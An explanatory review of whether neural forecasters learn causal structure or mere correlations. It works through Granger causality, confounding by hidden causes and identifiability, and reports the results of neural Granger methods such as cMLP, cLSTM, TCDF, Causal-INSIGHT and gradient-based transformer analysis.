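# Whether deep networks learn causal structure or only correlations from time-series and graph data

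## What causal structure means for a trained network, and how it is tested

The causal structure of a system is which of its variables affect which others. Deep neural networks receive no direct information about this structure. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights in small steps until its predictions are close to the recorded outcomes. The network can use any input that improves its predictions, whether that input causes the outcome or only accompanies it. For example, a falling barometer is a very good predictor of a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm.

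Researchers have tested whether networks of several designs, trained in this way, nevertheless rely on causes. They have mostly used time series (measurements of one or more quantities at successive moments) and graphs (sets of items with connections between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule). The answer matters to anyone who wants to act on a forecast or use a network in conditions that differ from those of its training data.

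### The networks

The simplest design, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), passes a fixed-length list of inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. A convolutional network (CNN) applies the same small filters at every position along a sequence or across an image, so it can detect a pattern anywhere in the input.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory c from step to step. *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series* (Tank, Shojaie and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard form, in which the network computes a forget gate f, an input gate i and an output gate o at each step. All three are numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current input and the previous output. The new memory is f times the old memory plus i times new content, and o controls how much of the memory reaches the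 prediction. An event from many steps back can therefore still affect the forecast.

A transformer combines the items of a sequence by attention. For each item, it computes a weight for every other item and takes the weighted average of their contents. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node of a graph and updates it over several rounds using messages from neighbouring nodes.

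These designs differ in which functions they fit easily and in how they handle inputs unlike any in the training data, but they share a target. If the training error is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, the best possible prediction is the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs. More data and a larger network bring the prediction closer to that average, but the average describes the recorded data and need not reflect what causes the outcome.

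### Structural causal models and interventions

The usual formal description of causal structure is the structural causal model, a set of equations that each describe how a variable's direct causes and a noise term produce it. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) writes each equation as v ← f(pa, u), where pa stands for the direct causes inside the model, called parents, and u for influences from outside it. An arrow replaces the equals sign because changing the right-hand side changes v, but forcing v to a new value leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects. In a graph of time series, each arrow also has a lag, the delay between cause and effect.

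An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and keeps all the other equations. This removes every arrow into X from the graph. Observing X = x instead selects the cases in which X took that value, along with whatever caused it to do so.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the difference with invented medical figures. A quarter of patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all of the resistant patients have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors usually give a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure, but it helps only resistant patients and harms the rest. Of the patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone received the drug, and 40% if nobody did. A network that predicts survival from drug use alone would correctly forecast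 a 74% chance for a patient who had taken the drug, but that forecast would badly mislead doctors deciding whether to prescribe it.

In this case the records can give the right answer if they include blood pressure. Among treated patients, all of those with high blood pressure survive and under 2% of the others do. Weighting these rates by how common high blood pressure is in the whole population (24%) gives a survival rate of 25% if everyone were treated. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 40% if no one were. Blood pressure is an adjustment set here, which *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of variables such that, once their values are known, seeing X = x and setting X = x give the same distribution for the outcome. Which sets qualify depends on the causal graph, which is not in the patient records.

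Larger graphs are built from a few small patterns, which *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks* (2025) defines for time series. In a chain, the past of A helps to predict B and the past of B helps to predict C. In a fork, the past of A helps to predict both B and C, because A is a common cause. In a collider, A and B are separate causes of C. A and C correlate in a chain, but the correlation vanishes once B is known. The same happens to the correlation between B and C in a fork once A is known. In a collider, A and B are unrelated until C is known, and then they become related. If C = A + B, for example, a network that must predict A from B and C will use B heavily, though B neither causes A nor results from it. Time order gives a forecaster some protection against this, since its inputs all come from the past, but a network that classifies a whole graph or image at once lacks this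 protection.

### Granger causality

Because an effect never precedes its cause, time series allow a test that needs no experiment. The economist Clive Granger proposed it in 1969. Butler and colleagues present the classical version as a comparison of two models, which for two series are:

Reduced model: Y(t) = a₁Y(t−1) + … + a_Q Y(t−Q) + noise

Full model: the same, plus b₁X(t−1) + … + b_Q X(t−Q)

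Q is the window length, the number of past steps the models can use. If the full model has a reliably smaller prediction error, X Granger-causes Y. When the data contain other series, both models also include their pasts, so X counts as a cause only if its past adds predictive information that no other recorded series provides. Tank and colleagues define the nonlinear version using the prediction function: X is Granger non-causal for Y if changing X's past, with the other inputs held fixed, never changes the function's value. Neural Granger methods use a network as that function.

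Nothing in this definition involves an intervention, and a small system is enough to show what follows from that. Let Z be rainfall over a range of hills, X the flow of a river one day later, and Y the flow of a different river two days later, all measured as departures from their averages:

X(t) = Z(t−1) + e(t)

Y(t) = Z(t−2) + n(t)

The rainfall Z varies at random from day to day, and Z, e and n are independent with variance 1. X has no effect on Y. Suppose nobody has recorded the rain. Yesterday's X contains Z(t−2), the same rainfall that reaches Y today. X(t−1) has variance 2 and covariance 1 with Y(t), so regressing Y(t) on X(t−1) gives a slope of 0.5 and reduces the mean squared error from 2, the variance of Y, to 1.5. Earlier values of X and Y do not reduce it further. X therefore Granger-causes Y, and any competent forecaster trained on data from the two rivers will use X.

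If an engineer then sets the first river's flow at random, with the same variance as before, X(t−1) no longer contains any information about Y(t). The fitted rule still adds half of X to its forecast. That term is now noise with variance 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the error rises to 2.5, which is worse than that of a forecast that ignores X. Recording Z removes the problem, because the regression then puts a weight of 1 on Z(t−2) and 0 on X(t−1).

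| Forecast of Y(t) | Squared error, X as recorded | Squared error, X randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average (ignores X) | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 × X(t−1), with Z hidden | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Z(t−2), with Z observed | 1 | 1 |

Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, use the same delays, one step to one series and two to the other, as their standard case of a false Granger arrow. *Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) shows, under stated assumptions, that a hidden common cause can produce a one-way arrow only if it reaches the second series later than the first. The paper therefore recommends discarding pairs in which each series appears to cause the other. This filter removes some false arrows, but also some real feedback loops. It would not discard the two rivers, since Y does not help to predict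 X.

### When Granger causality and causation coincide

The most demanding condition is causal sufficiency, the absence of hidden confounders (unrecorded common causes). Butler and colleagues call it entirely untestable, so researchers must defend it with expert judgement about the system. An unrecorded variable is harmless, however, if it only lies on the path from X to Y. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) distinguishes this case from confounding because X still causes Y through the hidden mediator, and the only mistake would be to call the effect direct.

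Recording the confounder may not be enough either if the measurement is noisy. If the rain gauge adds an error of variance 1 to Z, the gauge and the first river are two equally noisy readings of the same rainfall. The best forecast of Y gives each a weight of one third. Its error is 1.33, compared with 1.5 for the gauge alone, so X Granger-causes Y again. Yuan and Shou also list measurement noise as a source of both false and missed arrows.

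The window must also be long enough to include Z(t−2). A forecaster given exact rainfall for yesterday only will use X(t−1) instead, with the old slope of 0.5. But a very long window includes irrelevant lags, which add noise to the estimates and, as Butler and colleagues note, raise the rate of false discoveries.

Data must be sampled often enough to capture the lag between cause and effect. If the hydrologists keep only every second day of their records, they can still detect the arrow from Z to Y, which has a lag of two days. They lose the arrow from Z to X, which has a lag of one day, because the rain that fed the river on each recorded day fell on a day that is missing. Averaging over longer periods can instead put cause and effect in the same time step, where a test that uses only past values cannot detect the effect. Butler and colleagues regard apparently instantaneous causation as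 a frequent sign that the sampling rate is too low.

Lastly, the system must have some randomness of its own. Yuan and Shou describe two series that copy each other exactly, X(t) = Y(t−1) and Y(t) = X(t−1), so each is the sole cause of the other. But X(t) also equals X(t−2), so X's past already predicts X perfectly and Y's past adds nothing. The same holds for Y, so the test detects no causal link in either direction.

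### Why a larger network does not settle the matter

It is natural to hope that a sufficiently powerful network, given enough data on the two rivers, would notice that X is not really driving Y. The data do not allow it. Suppose that all the noises have Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, and compare a rival system in which X(t) is pure noise of variance 2 and

Y(t) = 0.5 × X(t−1) + m(t),

where m is independent noise of variance 1.5. Here the first river does feed the second. Yet X and Y have the same variances as before and the same covariance at every delay, and for Gaussian variables with zero mean these fix the whole distribution. Records from the two systems are statistically indistinguishable, while raising X(t−1) by one unit raises Y(t) by half a unit in the rival system and by nothing in the original. In fact, with a hidden common cause of suitable strength, the same records are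 compatible with any linear effect of X on Y, including a negative one. In other words, the effect is not identifiable: the data and the assumptions do not fix it uniquely.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that this problem is general. Their causal hierarchy theorem concerns three layers of questions distinguished by the computer scientist Judea Pearl: what one expects to see, what would happen under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case under different conditions. For structural causal models with finitely many variables and values and no causal loops, the answers in one layer almost never determine the answers in the next. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being one. Between the first two layers there are no exceptions, because every such model has a counterpart with identical observational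 data but different effects of interventions.

The absence of a correlation also doesn't rule out a causal effect. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models that produce the same observational data, in which treatment and recovery are independent and each occurs half the time. In the first model, the treatment does nothing. In the second, it would cure a quarter of all patients, but those patients never choose to take it, so the data don't show the effect. Treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at one half in the first model and raise it to three quarters in the second.

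*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extends to causal models the well-known result that neural networks can approximate practically any function. It proves that for every structural causal model of the finite kind, there is a neural causal model, with a network in place of each equation, that matches it in all three layers. The paper also shows that training on observational data does not, in general, find this matching model. Many neural causal models fit the observations perfectly, and so have the same training error, but predict different effects of interventions. Neither more capacity nor more observational data solves this problem, because the observations lack the information needed to tell these models apart.

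Data alone may not determine a causal effect, but added assumptions can make it identifiable. Xia and colleagues build a known causal graph into the network. Each component receives only the inputs the graph permits, and components share hidden noise only where the graph permits a confounder. If the graph makes an effect identifiable, replacing the equation for the cause with a constant in the trained model gives the correct answer, even when the learned functions differ from the true ones. To test whether an effect is identifiable, they train two copies of the model to fit the data equally well, while maximizing the effect in one and minimizing it in the other. If the copies still agree on the effect, the data and the graph are enough to determine it. For two rivers with a possible common cause, the copies would give different estimates.

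Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. Researchers often recover parts of a causal graph from observational data by assuming, for example, that independence in the data reflects a missing arrow in the graph. An ordinary forecaster may also predict an intervention's effect correctly, and will do so if its inputs happen to include an adjustment set and it uses them properly. But correct predictions about interventions are not guaranteed, and the training error does not show when they are wrong.

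### Three questions and their tests

"Has the network learned causal structure?" can mean at least three things, and a network can pass on one count and fail on another.

In one sense, a network has learned causal structure if its predictions depend on the true causes of the outcome and on nothing else. Experimenters test this by removing or clamping an input. To remove X, they train a second network without the past of X and compare the two networks' errors, as in Granger's test. To clamp X, they keep the trained network and hold X constant, or vary it, to see whether the prediction changes. The results can differ because removal measures what information the data contain, while clamping measures how one particular network uses it. For example, if the data contain a duplicate of X, retraining without X does not increase the error, even if the original network relied entirely on X. Clamping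 can produce combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, where the network's behaviour may be arbitrary.

Repeating such a test for every pair of series gives the model-implied graph, which shows the inputs that the predictions depend on. If the experimenters wrote the simulation, they can compare this graph with the true one. A common score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of arrows in the model-implied graph that are real) and recall (the share of real arrows that it includes). For the rain and the two rivers, two of the six possible arrows between different series are real. If a network's graph contains both of these and a false arrow from X to Y, its precision is 2/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.8.

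F1 requires a cut-off between arrow and no arrow. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a real arrow gets a higher score than a false one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. Tank and colleagues obtain the curve by training under a range of penalties that force more and more input weights to exactly zero, and recording which arrows remain under each one. AUROC can make a method look better than it is when real arrows are rare. Suppose 100 series have 100 real arrows among 9,900 possible ones, and every real arrow outranks 98% of the false ones. The AUROC is 0.98, but a cut-off low enough to keep all the real arrows also keeps 196 false ones, which gives an F1 of about 0.5.

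Learning causal structure can also mean that the network predicts what happens when someone sets X to a new value. Experimenters test this by comparing its prediction with the result of an intervention in a simulation. Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, runs the simulated system twice with identical noise, once with X raised by a fixed amount δ, and takes the difference in Y as the true effect. Bai then gives the network both versions of X and takes the difference between its forecasts as its estimate of the effect. For any forecaster that is optimal on observational data, Bai shows that this estimate equals the true effect plus a confounding term. That term is zero if the variables the forecaster uses block every path that a common cause opens between X and Y. When the rain is unrecorded, the estimate for the two rivers is 0.5δ, all of it due to confounding. A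 network that ignored X would correctly estimate 0 here, but it would also estimate 0 in a system where X strongly affects Y, so experimenters also need to test cases with a real effect.

The remaining meaning is accuracy under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data. The experimenter changes the test distribution and measures the error again, which requires no knowledge of the causal graph. The result depends on what changes. Randomizing X makes the forecaster that relies on the first river highly inaccurate. But if a more erratic climate raises the variance of the rainfall from 1 to 4, the same forecaster's error rises from 1.5 to 2.25, while the error of a forecaster that ignores X rises from 2 to 5. Using the spurious input then reduces the error by 2.75, compared with 0.5 before the shift. *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced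 Heterogeneity* (2025) makes a similar point about causal discovery: when the links from a hidden confounder to the recorded series stay stable, the false dependence between those series can be as constant across environments as a real one.

Relying on true causes doesn't protect a forecast against every shift either. If engineers build a diversion that makes heavy rain lower the second river as much as it used to raise it, the forecast from Z(t−2) has an error of 5, while a forecast that ignores the rain has an error of 2. A body of theory describes the kinds of shift under which predicting from causes alone helps.

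## Small MLP, CNN and LSTM forecasters tested for Granger causality

The earliest neural methods for finding Granger-causal graphs built input selection into the network. Tank and colleagues trained a separate MLP or LSTM for each series and penalized it for every input series it used. A year later, Nauta, Bucur and Seifert (2019), in *Causal Discovery with Attention-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced TCDF, which trains a CNN for each series and gives every input series an attention score. Both methods push the network to use few inputs, so their results don't show what an ordinary forecaster learns when it is trained only to predict accurately. Two more recent papers address that question directly.

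### Networks that select their inputs

Tank and colleagues call their networks cMLP and cLSTM. For each series i, training minimizes

Σ (xᵢ(t) − forecast)² + λ Σ ‖Wⱼ‖

where the first sum runs over time and the second over the input series j. Wⱼ contains all the weights that connect series j to the network's first layer, ‖Wⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets the price of using an input. If series j does not reduce the error by enough to cover its price, training sets all of its weights to exactly zero, and the forecast no longer depends on it. The series that keep nonzero weights become the arrows into i. The resulting graph depends on λ. In one linear test system, λ = 0.01 left some false arrows and some delays that were too long, while λ = 0.037 gave an almost perfect graph.

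The main test system was Lorenz-96, a simplified climate model whose variables form a ring:

dxᵢ/dt = (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₂) xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ + F

Each variable depends on itself and three neighbours, and a larger forcing constant F makes the system more chaotic. Tank and colleagues also simulated a linear system of 20 series. Their AUROC scores (averages over five simulations for Lorenz-96, a single run for the linear system) were:

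| System | Time steps | cMLP | cLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz-96, F = 10 | 500 | 0.957 | 0.761 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 10 | 1000 | 0.991 | 0.900 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 40 | 500 | 0.865 | 0.875 |
| Lorenz-96, F = 40 | 1000 | 0.920 | 0.963 |
| Linear | 500 | 0.935 | 0.636 |
| Linear | 1000 | 0.970 | 0.875 |

The LSTM did much worse than the MLP on short linear series, even though the linear system is the simpler one. Tank and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of storing earlier values in the LSTM's memory, while the MLP receives those values directly as inputs.

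They used a separate network for each series because the weights of a joint network are hard to interpret. When one network forecasts every series through the same hidden layer, series j needs nonzero input weights if it helps predict any of them, so those weights do not show which series it affects. Horváth, Sultan and Ombao (2022), in *Granger Causality using Neural Networks*, accepted this argument and warned that modelling all the series together "might lead to misleading results".

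TCDF also uses separate networks, but it adds a check after training. For each input with a high attention score, it shuffles that series' values in time and measures whether the trained network's forecasts get worse. If they barely change, TCDF removes the causal link from that input. On nine datasets of 25 stock-return series with known links, Nauta and colleagues obtained an F1 of 0.64 with the check and 0.22 without it, though the check changed nothing on simulated fMRI data (brain scans that track blood flow). High attention is thus an unreliable sign that a network's accuracy depends on an input. Nauta and colleagues also assumed that most neural networks, when trained for accuracy, encode only correlations.

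### One joint network with no penalty on its inputs

Sultan and Ombao, two of the three researchers who had warned against joint networks, later tested one in *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality* (2025). They still think the weights of a joint network are hard to interpret, but they argue that because Granger causality is about prediction, the network's errors may reveal it.

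Their procedure relies on dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Practitioners normally turn dropout off after training, but Sultan and Ombao leave it on, so each pass through the test data uses a different random part of the network. To test for an arrow from X to Y, they run each pass twice with the same units switched off, once with all the series and once with the whole past of X set to zero, and compare the mean squared errors for Y. The score for the arrow is the share of passes in which the error is larger without X.

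Because a single network makes both forecasts, the procedure clamps X instead of removing it. One training variant also blanks out whole input series at random. This trains the network to forecast with series missing, so its forecast without X should come closer to that of a network that never had X. *GLACIAL* (2022) had already combined this kind of input dropout with a joint forecaster for medical studies that follow many patients over time, using accuracy on held-out patients to look for causal links.

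The score measures how often the error rises, not by how much, and all the passes use the same test data. A useless series that happens to improve the forecasts slightly on that test set may therefore do so in nearly every pass and get a score close to 1. More passes would not correct this, because they average out the randomness of dropout but not the chance effects of using one test sample.

Sultan and Ombao first applied the method to chains, forks and colliders of three series. Each series followed the equation

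Xᵢ(t) = 0.5 Xᵢ(t−1) + 0.25 Xᵢ(t−2) + Σ tanh|Xⱼ(t−1)| + noise

where the sum runs over the direct causes of i, and tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off for large inputs. Because of the absolute value, a high and an equally low value of the cause have the same effect. A cause that fluctuates symmetrically around zero therefore has no linear correlation with its effect, and a linear Granger test would miss the arrow. The network found it in most cases. With 1000 time steps and three random datasets per structure, the average AUROC was 0.88 for the chain and 1.00 for both the fork and the collider.

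Each AUROC behind these averages summarizes only eight comparisons between a real and a false arrow, because three series have six possible arrows, of which two are real. The chain's scores have a standard deviation of 0.18, which is what perfect scores on two datasets and five of eight comparisons right on the third would give. The fork and collider results are still unlikely to be luck, because a random ranking would put both real arrows on top only once in 15 attempts on average, and the network did so six times out of six.

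The fork and the collider are also easier here than commonly thought. The common cause in the fork is one of the recorded series, so the network doesn't need to use one effect as a proxy for it when predicting the other. In the collider, the network forecasts each cause from past values only, and this time order guards against collider bias.

Sultan and Ombao's larger simulations were four runs of a linear system with delays of up to three steps and two runs of Lorenz-96 with 20 variables, F = 20 and 1000 time steps. They report that dropout in the hidden layers and a general penalty on large weights were enough for the network to learn the Granger-causal structure in both systems, without any penalty aimed at selecting inputs. Two runs show little about how much the Lorenz-96 result varies. Ordinary regression can also recover a linear system like this one, so the linear result does not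 show any special ability of neural networks, and *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* reports linear baselines that match or beat a neural readout on several benchmarks.

Sultan and Ombao later revised the paper under the title *Emergent Granger Causality in Neural Networks*. The revision compares CNNs, LSTMs and transformers as the joint network and presents the approach as a strong baseline that needs less tuning than sparse methods. The first version states that a well-regularized model can learn the true Granger-causal structure, and the revision limits this claim to "specific settings".

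### Clamping one input of a frozen network

Sultan and Ombao blank out the whole history of a series. Redden, Wang and Li (2026), in *Causal-INSIGHT*, change much less of it, and their method also shows how long an effect takes to appear. They train a forecaster, freeze its weights and record its predictions for every series. Then they set one series to an extreme value at a single time step, usually the highest value it reaches in the data, and run the network again. For each pair of series, the largest change in the predictions gives the strength of the possible causal arrow, and the time of that change gives the delay. The procedure doesn't need access to the network's weights. Gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, are an alternative that doesn't require choosing an extreme value.

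Ranking the arrows by strength still leaves open how many to keep. Redden and colleagues choose the number with a score they call Qbic, for which lower is better:

Qbic = Σ [ n log(MSEⱼ) + λ kⱼ log(n) ]

The sum runs over all series j, n is the number of predicted time points and kⱼ is the number of arrows into j. MSEⱼ is the network's mean squared error for j when its only inputs are the causes of j in the candidate graph. An extra arrow improves the score if it reduces n log(MSEⱼ) by more than λ log(n). Redden and colleagues set λ to 0.4 throughout, so an arrow has to reduce the error by about 0.3% in a series of 1000 steps, but by 3% in a series of 50. On the simulated fMRI data, the graphs that Qbic selected reached on average 91% of the best F1 available at any number of arrows.

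The method keeps at most one direction for each pair of series, so it cannot represent two series that affect each other. Its networks also receive the current values of all series except the one they are predicting. If a cause acts within a single time step, the current value of its effect can therefore help predict the cause, and the method can mistake the effect for the cause. A network restricted to past inputs cannot make this mistake.

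Redden and colleagues used an MLP, a CNN, an LSTM and CausalFormer, a transformer designed for causal discovery. The test data included ten simulations each of four small structures: a fork, a collider, a mediator (one variable affects another through a third) and a diamond (one variable affects another by two routes). The data also included ten simulations of Lorenz-96 with ten variables and 28 simulated fMRI datasets with 5 to 50 series. The table shows the average F1, with cMLP and cLSTM for comparison.

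| Data | MLP | CNN | LSTM | CausalFormer | cMLP | cLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Collider | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Mediator | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Diamond | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Lorenz-96 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Simulated fMRI | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

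On the small structures, the ordinary networks do better than the networks with a penalty on their inputs, which supports Sultan and Ombao's view that a forecaster doesn't need such a penalty. Neither the CNN nor the LSTM is clearly better. The CNN scores higher on the fork, the mediator and the diamond, and the LSTM on the other three rows, but most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between datasets. On the mediator, for example, the CNN scores 0.86 and the LSTM 0.84, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.13. Training choices may matter as much as the architecture. *Nonlinear Granger Causality Analysis Using Neural Network Architectures for Sequential Data* compares MLPs, LSTMs and a related recurrent design on pairs of chaotic series, and examines how training parameters alone can alter the causality estimate.

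On the fork, the MLP's graphs are about as accurate as the LSTM's, but they give the right delay for only 41% of the correct arrows, compared with 89% for the LSTM. In a series that changes slowly, neighbouring values are similar, so a network can forecast well by using the right cause at the wrong time. A low score may also come from the way the graph is extracted, rather than from the network's failure to learn. When Redden and colleagues replaced CausalFormer's extraction procedure with their own, the share of correct delays rose by a median of 0.30 over 50 datasets. The median gain in F1 was 0.014 and not statistically significant.

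### How much of the score comes from the network

An F1 of 0.5 or 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing what a trivial graph would score. The method allows arrows from a series to itself, which are usually easy to find because most series depend on their own past. If all three series in a fork do, the true graph has five arrows, three of them from a series to itself. A graph with only those three has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75, although it contains no information about how the series affect each other. CausalFormer also averages 0.75 on the fork, and the CNN's 0.85 is a modest improvement.

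Lorenz-96 is a clearer case because its equation fixes the graph. Each of the ten variables depends on itself and three others, so 40 of the 100 possible arrows are real, and a graph with all 100 has an F1 of 0.57. Causal-INSIGHT cannot return that graph because it keeps only one direction per pair. If it kept all ten self-arrows and drew one arrow in a random direction for each of the 45 pairs, an average of 25 of its 55 arrows would be correct: the ten self-arrows, the ten between adjacent variables, which affect each other, and half of the ten for pairs with a one-way effect. That gives an F1 of 0.53.

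The MLP, CNN and LSTM scored 0.48, 0.50 and 0.55, so on this system their graphs are about as good as random graphs of suitable density. CausalFormer scored 0.73, well above that level, and the best possible score under the one-direction rule is 0.86.

An experiment by Redden and colleagues supports this. They randomly permuted the recorded responses to clamping, which kept the values but destroyed the information about which series had responded to which, and when. They then built and selected graphs as before. On Lorenz-96, the resulting graphs were still reasonable and only slightly less accurate. Much of an F1 score on this system must therefore come from the number of arrows Qbic selects and the density of the true graph, so a score near 0.5 is not evidence that a CNN or an LSTM has learned which variables affect which.

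Redden and colleagues used the same training configuration for all datasets, some of which had only 50 time steps, and did not try to get the best performance from each network. Their results are therefore not evidence that small networks cannot learn Granger causality. Tank and colleagues obtained AUROC scores above 0.9 on Lorenz-96 with small MLPs and LSTMs, though with a penalty on the inputs.

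Permuting the responses sharply reduced accuracy on the larger fMRI datasets, so the clamping signal does contribute there. But permuting also destroys the information about self-arrows. A test of whether a network has learned how different series affect each other would have to leave the self-arrows in place and permute only the rest, or exclude self-arrows from the score.

### From a matching graph to learned causes

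Training for accurate forecasts would be enough to explain even a perfect match. In most of these simulations, the recorded series include every common cause, and the true causes are the inputs that allow the most accurate forecast. A network that becomes accurate will therefore rely on them, as it would on any other input that reduced its error. Testing whether a network favours causes over other good predictors requires data in which the two differ, most commonly because of a hidden confounder. Redden and colleagues explicitly assume that there are no hidden confounders. Sultan and Ombao do not allow for them either, and in their simulations the networks receive every series in the system.

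The assumption fails in the previous section's example of two rivers if the rain is unrecorded. A well-trained network then forecasts the flow in the second river, Y, as half of the previous day's flow in the first, X, with an error of 1.5. Setting X to zero, as Sultan and Ombao do, raises the error to 2. Shuffling X, as Nauta and colleagues do, raises it to 2.5. Raising X by some amount at one time step, as Redden and colleagues do, raises the next day's forecast by half that amount. All three methods therefore produce an arrow from X to Y, although X has no effect on Y.

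The results would be the same in the rival system, where the first river feeds the second, because identical records produce the same forecaster. An engineer could tell the two systems apart by randomizing the flow of the actual river. The forecaster's error would then rise to 2.5 in the original system but stay at 1.5 in the rival one. Shuffling or clamping an input intervenes on the network and has no effect on the system that produced the data.

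Redden and colleagues call their graphs "model-implied" and state that, without further assumptions, these need not match the causal structure of the system. Sultan and Ombao likewise claim only Granger causality. They trained LSTMs on 20 seconds of EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp) from ten people with Alzheimer's disease and ten healthy people. The healthy group's graph had connections from frontal to temporal and central channels that the patients' graph lacked. The true graph is unknown, so these connections can't be checked against it, and a brain source that reaches several electrodes is a hidden common cause of their signals. The difference between the groups may be real and useful for diagnosis even if none of the connections represents one region's influence on another.

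Nauta and colleagues tested TCDF with hidden confounders in nine experiments on the stock-return data, each time deleting a series that affected two others. In three experiments, the deleted series had affected both others after the same delay, and TCDF drew arrows in both directions between them, which the method treats as the sign of a hidden common cause. In the other six, the delays differed, as they do for the two rivers, and TCDF did not detect the confounder. It drew no arrow between the two affected series in four of these and a false arrow in two. Both false arrows had passed the shuffling check that is meant to separate causes from correlations.

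## Transformers whose gradients recover the causal graph

Redden and colleagues offer their graphs as descriptions of a network, not of the system that produced the data. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) go much further in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, arguing that a transformer trained only to forecast encodes the system's true causal graph and that its gradients reveal that graph. They support this with a theorem stating when it holds, and with simulations in which the transformer often does better than algorithms designed to find causes.

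### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers systems in which each series follows an equation

Xᵢ(t) = fᵢ(direct causes, U(t), noise)

where the direct causes are past values of recorded series and U(t) stands for unrecorded influences. It has four main assumptions:

- Conditional exogeneity: given the direct causes of a series, the unrecorded influences on it are independent of all the other inputs.
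- No instantaneous effects: every cause takes at least one time step to act.
- Sufficient lags: the window of past values includes all the direct causes.
- Faithfulness: every independence in the data reflects the graph, and none results from effects that happen to cancel exactly.

Under these assumptions and some smoothness conditions, series j affects series i directly at lag ℓ exactly when

H = E[ (∂ log p(Xᵢ(t) | past) / ∂Xⱼ(t−ℓ))² ] > 0

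Here p is the probability density of the next value of series i, given the past of all recorded series. The derivative measures how much this density changes when one past value changes slightly, and H is the average of the squared derivative over the data.

The proof first shows that H = 0 for any input that is not a direct cause. Conditional exogeneity guarantees that such an input adds no information once the direct causes are known, so the density doesn't depend on it and the derivative is zero everywhere. Conversely, if H = 0, the density is the same for every value of the input, so the outcome is independent of that input given all the others. Faithfulness rules this out for a direct cause.

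If the noise is Gaussian with constant variance σ², H equals G/σ², where G is the average squared gradient of the best possible forecast. When the rain is recorded in the two-river example, the best forecast of Y(t) has a gradient of 1 with respect to Z(t−2) and 0 with respect to X(t−1), so the criterion gives the true arrow from the rain and no arrow from the first river. Without the rainfall record, the gradient with respect to X(t−1) is 0.5 and the error variance is 1.5. H is then 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17, and the criterion gives a false arrow from X to Y. The theorem does not cover this case because the unrecorded rain affects Y and is correlated with X(t−1), which violates conditional exogeneity.

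Conditional exogeneity allows some hidden common causes, such as rain that reaches both rivers after the same delay. Past flows in the first river would then contain no information about the rain reaching the second river today.

The proof does not depend on the transformer, because H is a property of the data's distribution. Wang and colleagues state that any model that fits this distribution well enough will do, and they obtained comparable graphs in many settings with a simple CNN. The causal interpretation comes entirely from the assumptions, above all conditional exogeneity, so it applies equally to any well-fitted regression. Halbert White and Xun Lu had proved in 2010 that, under this condition, Granger non-causality and the absence of a direct causal effect are equivalent, apart from exceptional cases. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this result and use faithfulness to exclude the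 exceptions.

The theorem is also broader than the experiments. H detects a cause that changes only the variance of the outcome, such as a news series that makes prices more volatile without moving their average. But Wang and colleagues trained all their networks on squared error, so the networks learn to predict only the average outcome, and their gradients miss this kind of cause.

### From relevance scores to arrows

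In the main experiments, every past value of every series is a separate item in the transformer's input, with learned labels for its series and its time. The network predicts the next value of each series, with no penalty on the number of inputs it uses.

Raw gradients are noisy in deep networks, so Wang and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backward from a prediction and divides it among the inputs. They define an input's relevance as its value times a gradient, which they compute with adjusted rules at attention layers, normalization layers and nonlinear functions. They score each arrow by the input's average absolute relevance over the data. This score is a proxy for G. For a linear forecast, it equals the absolute value of the input's weight times the input's average absolute value, so it ranks standardized inputs in roughly the same order as G.

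The theorem distinguishes zero relevance from any positive relevance, but a trained network gives every input some relevance. Wang and colleagues therefore keep the k highest-scoring inputs for each series. They used k = 3, the average number of causes per series they had set in their simulator, which gave the method the density of the true graph in advance.

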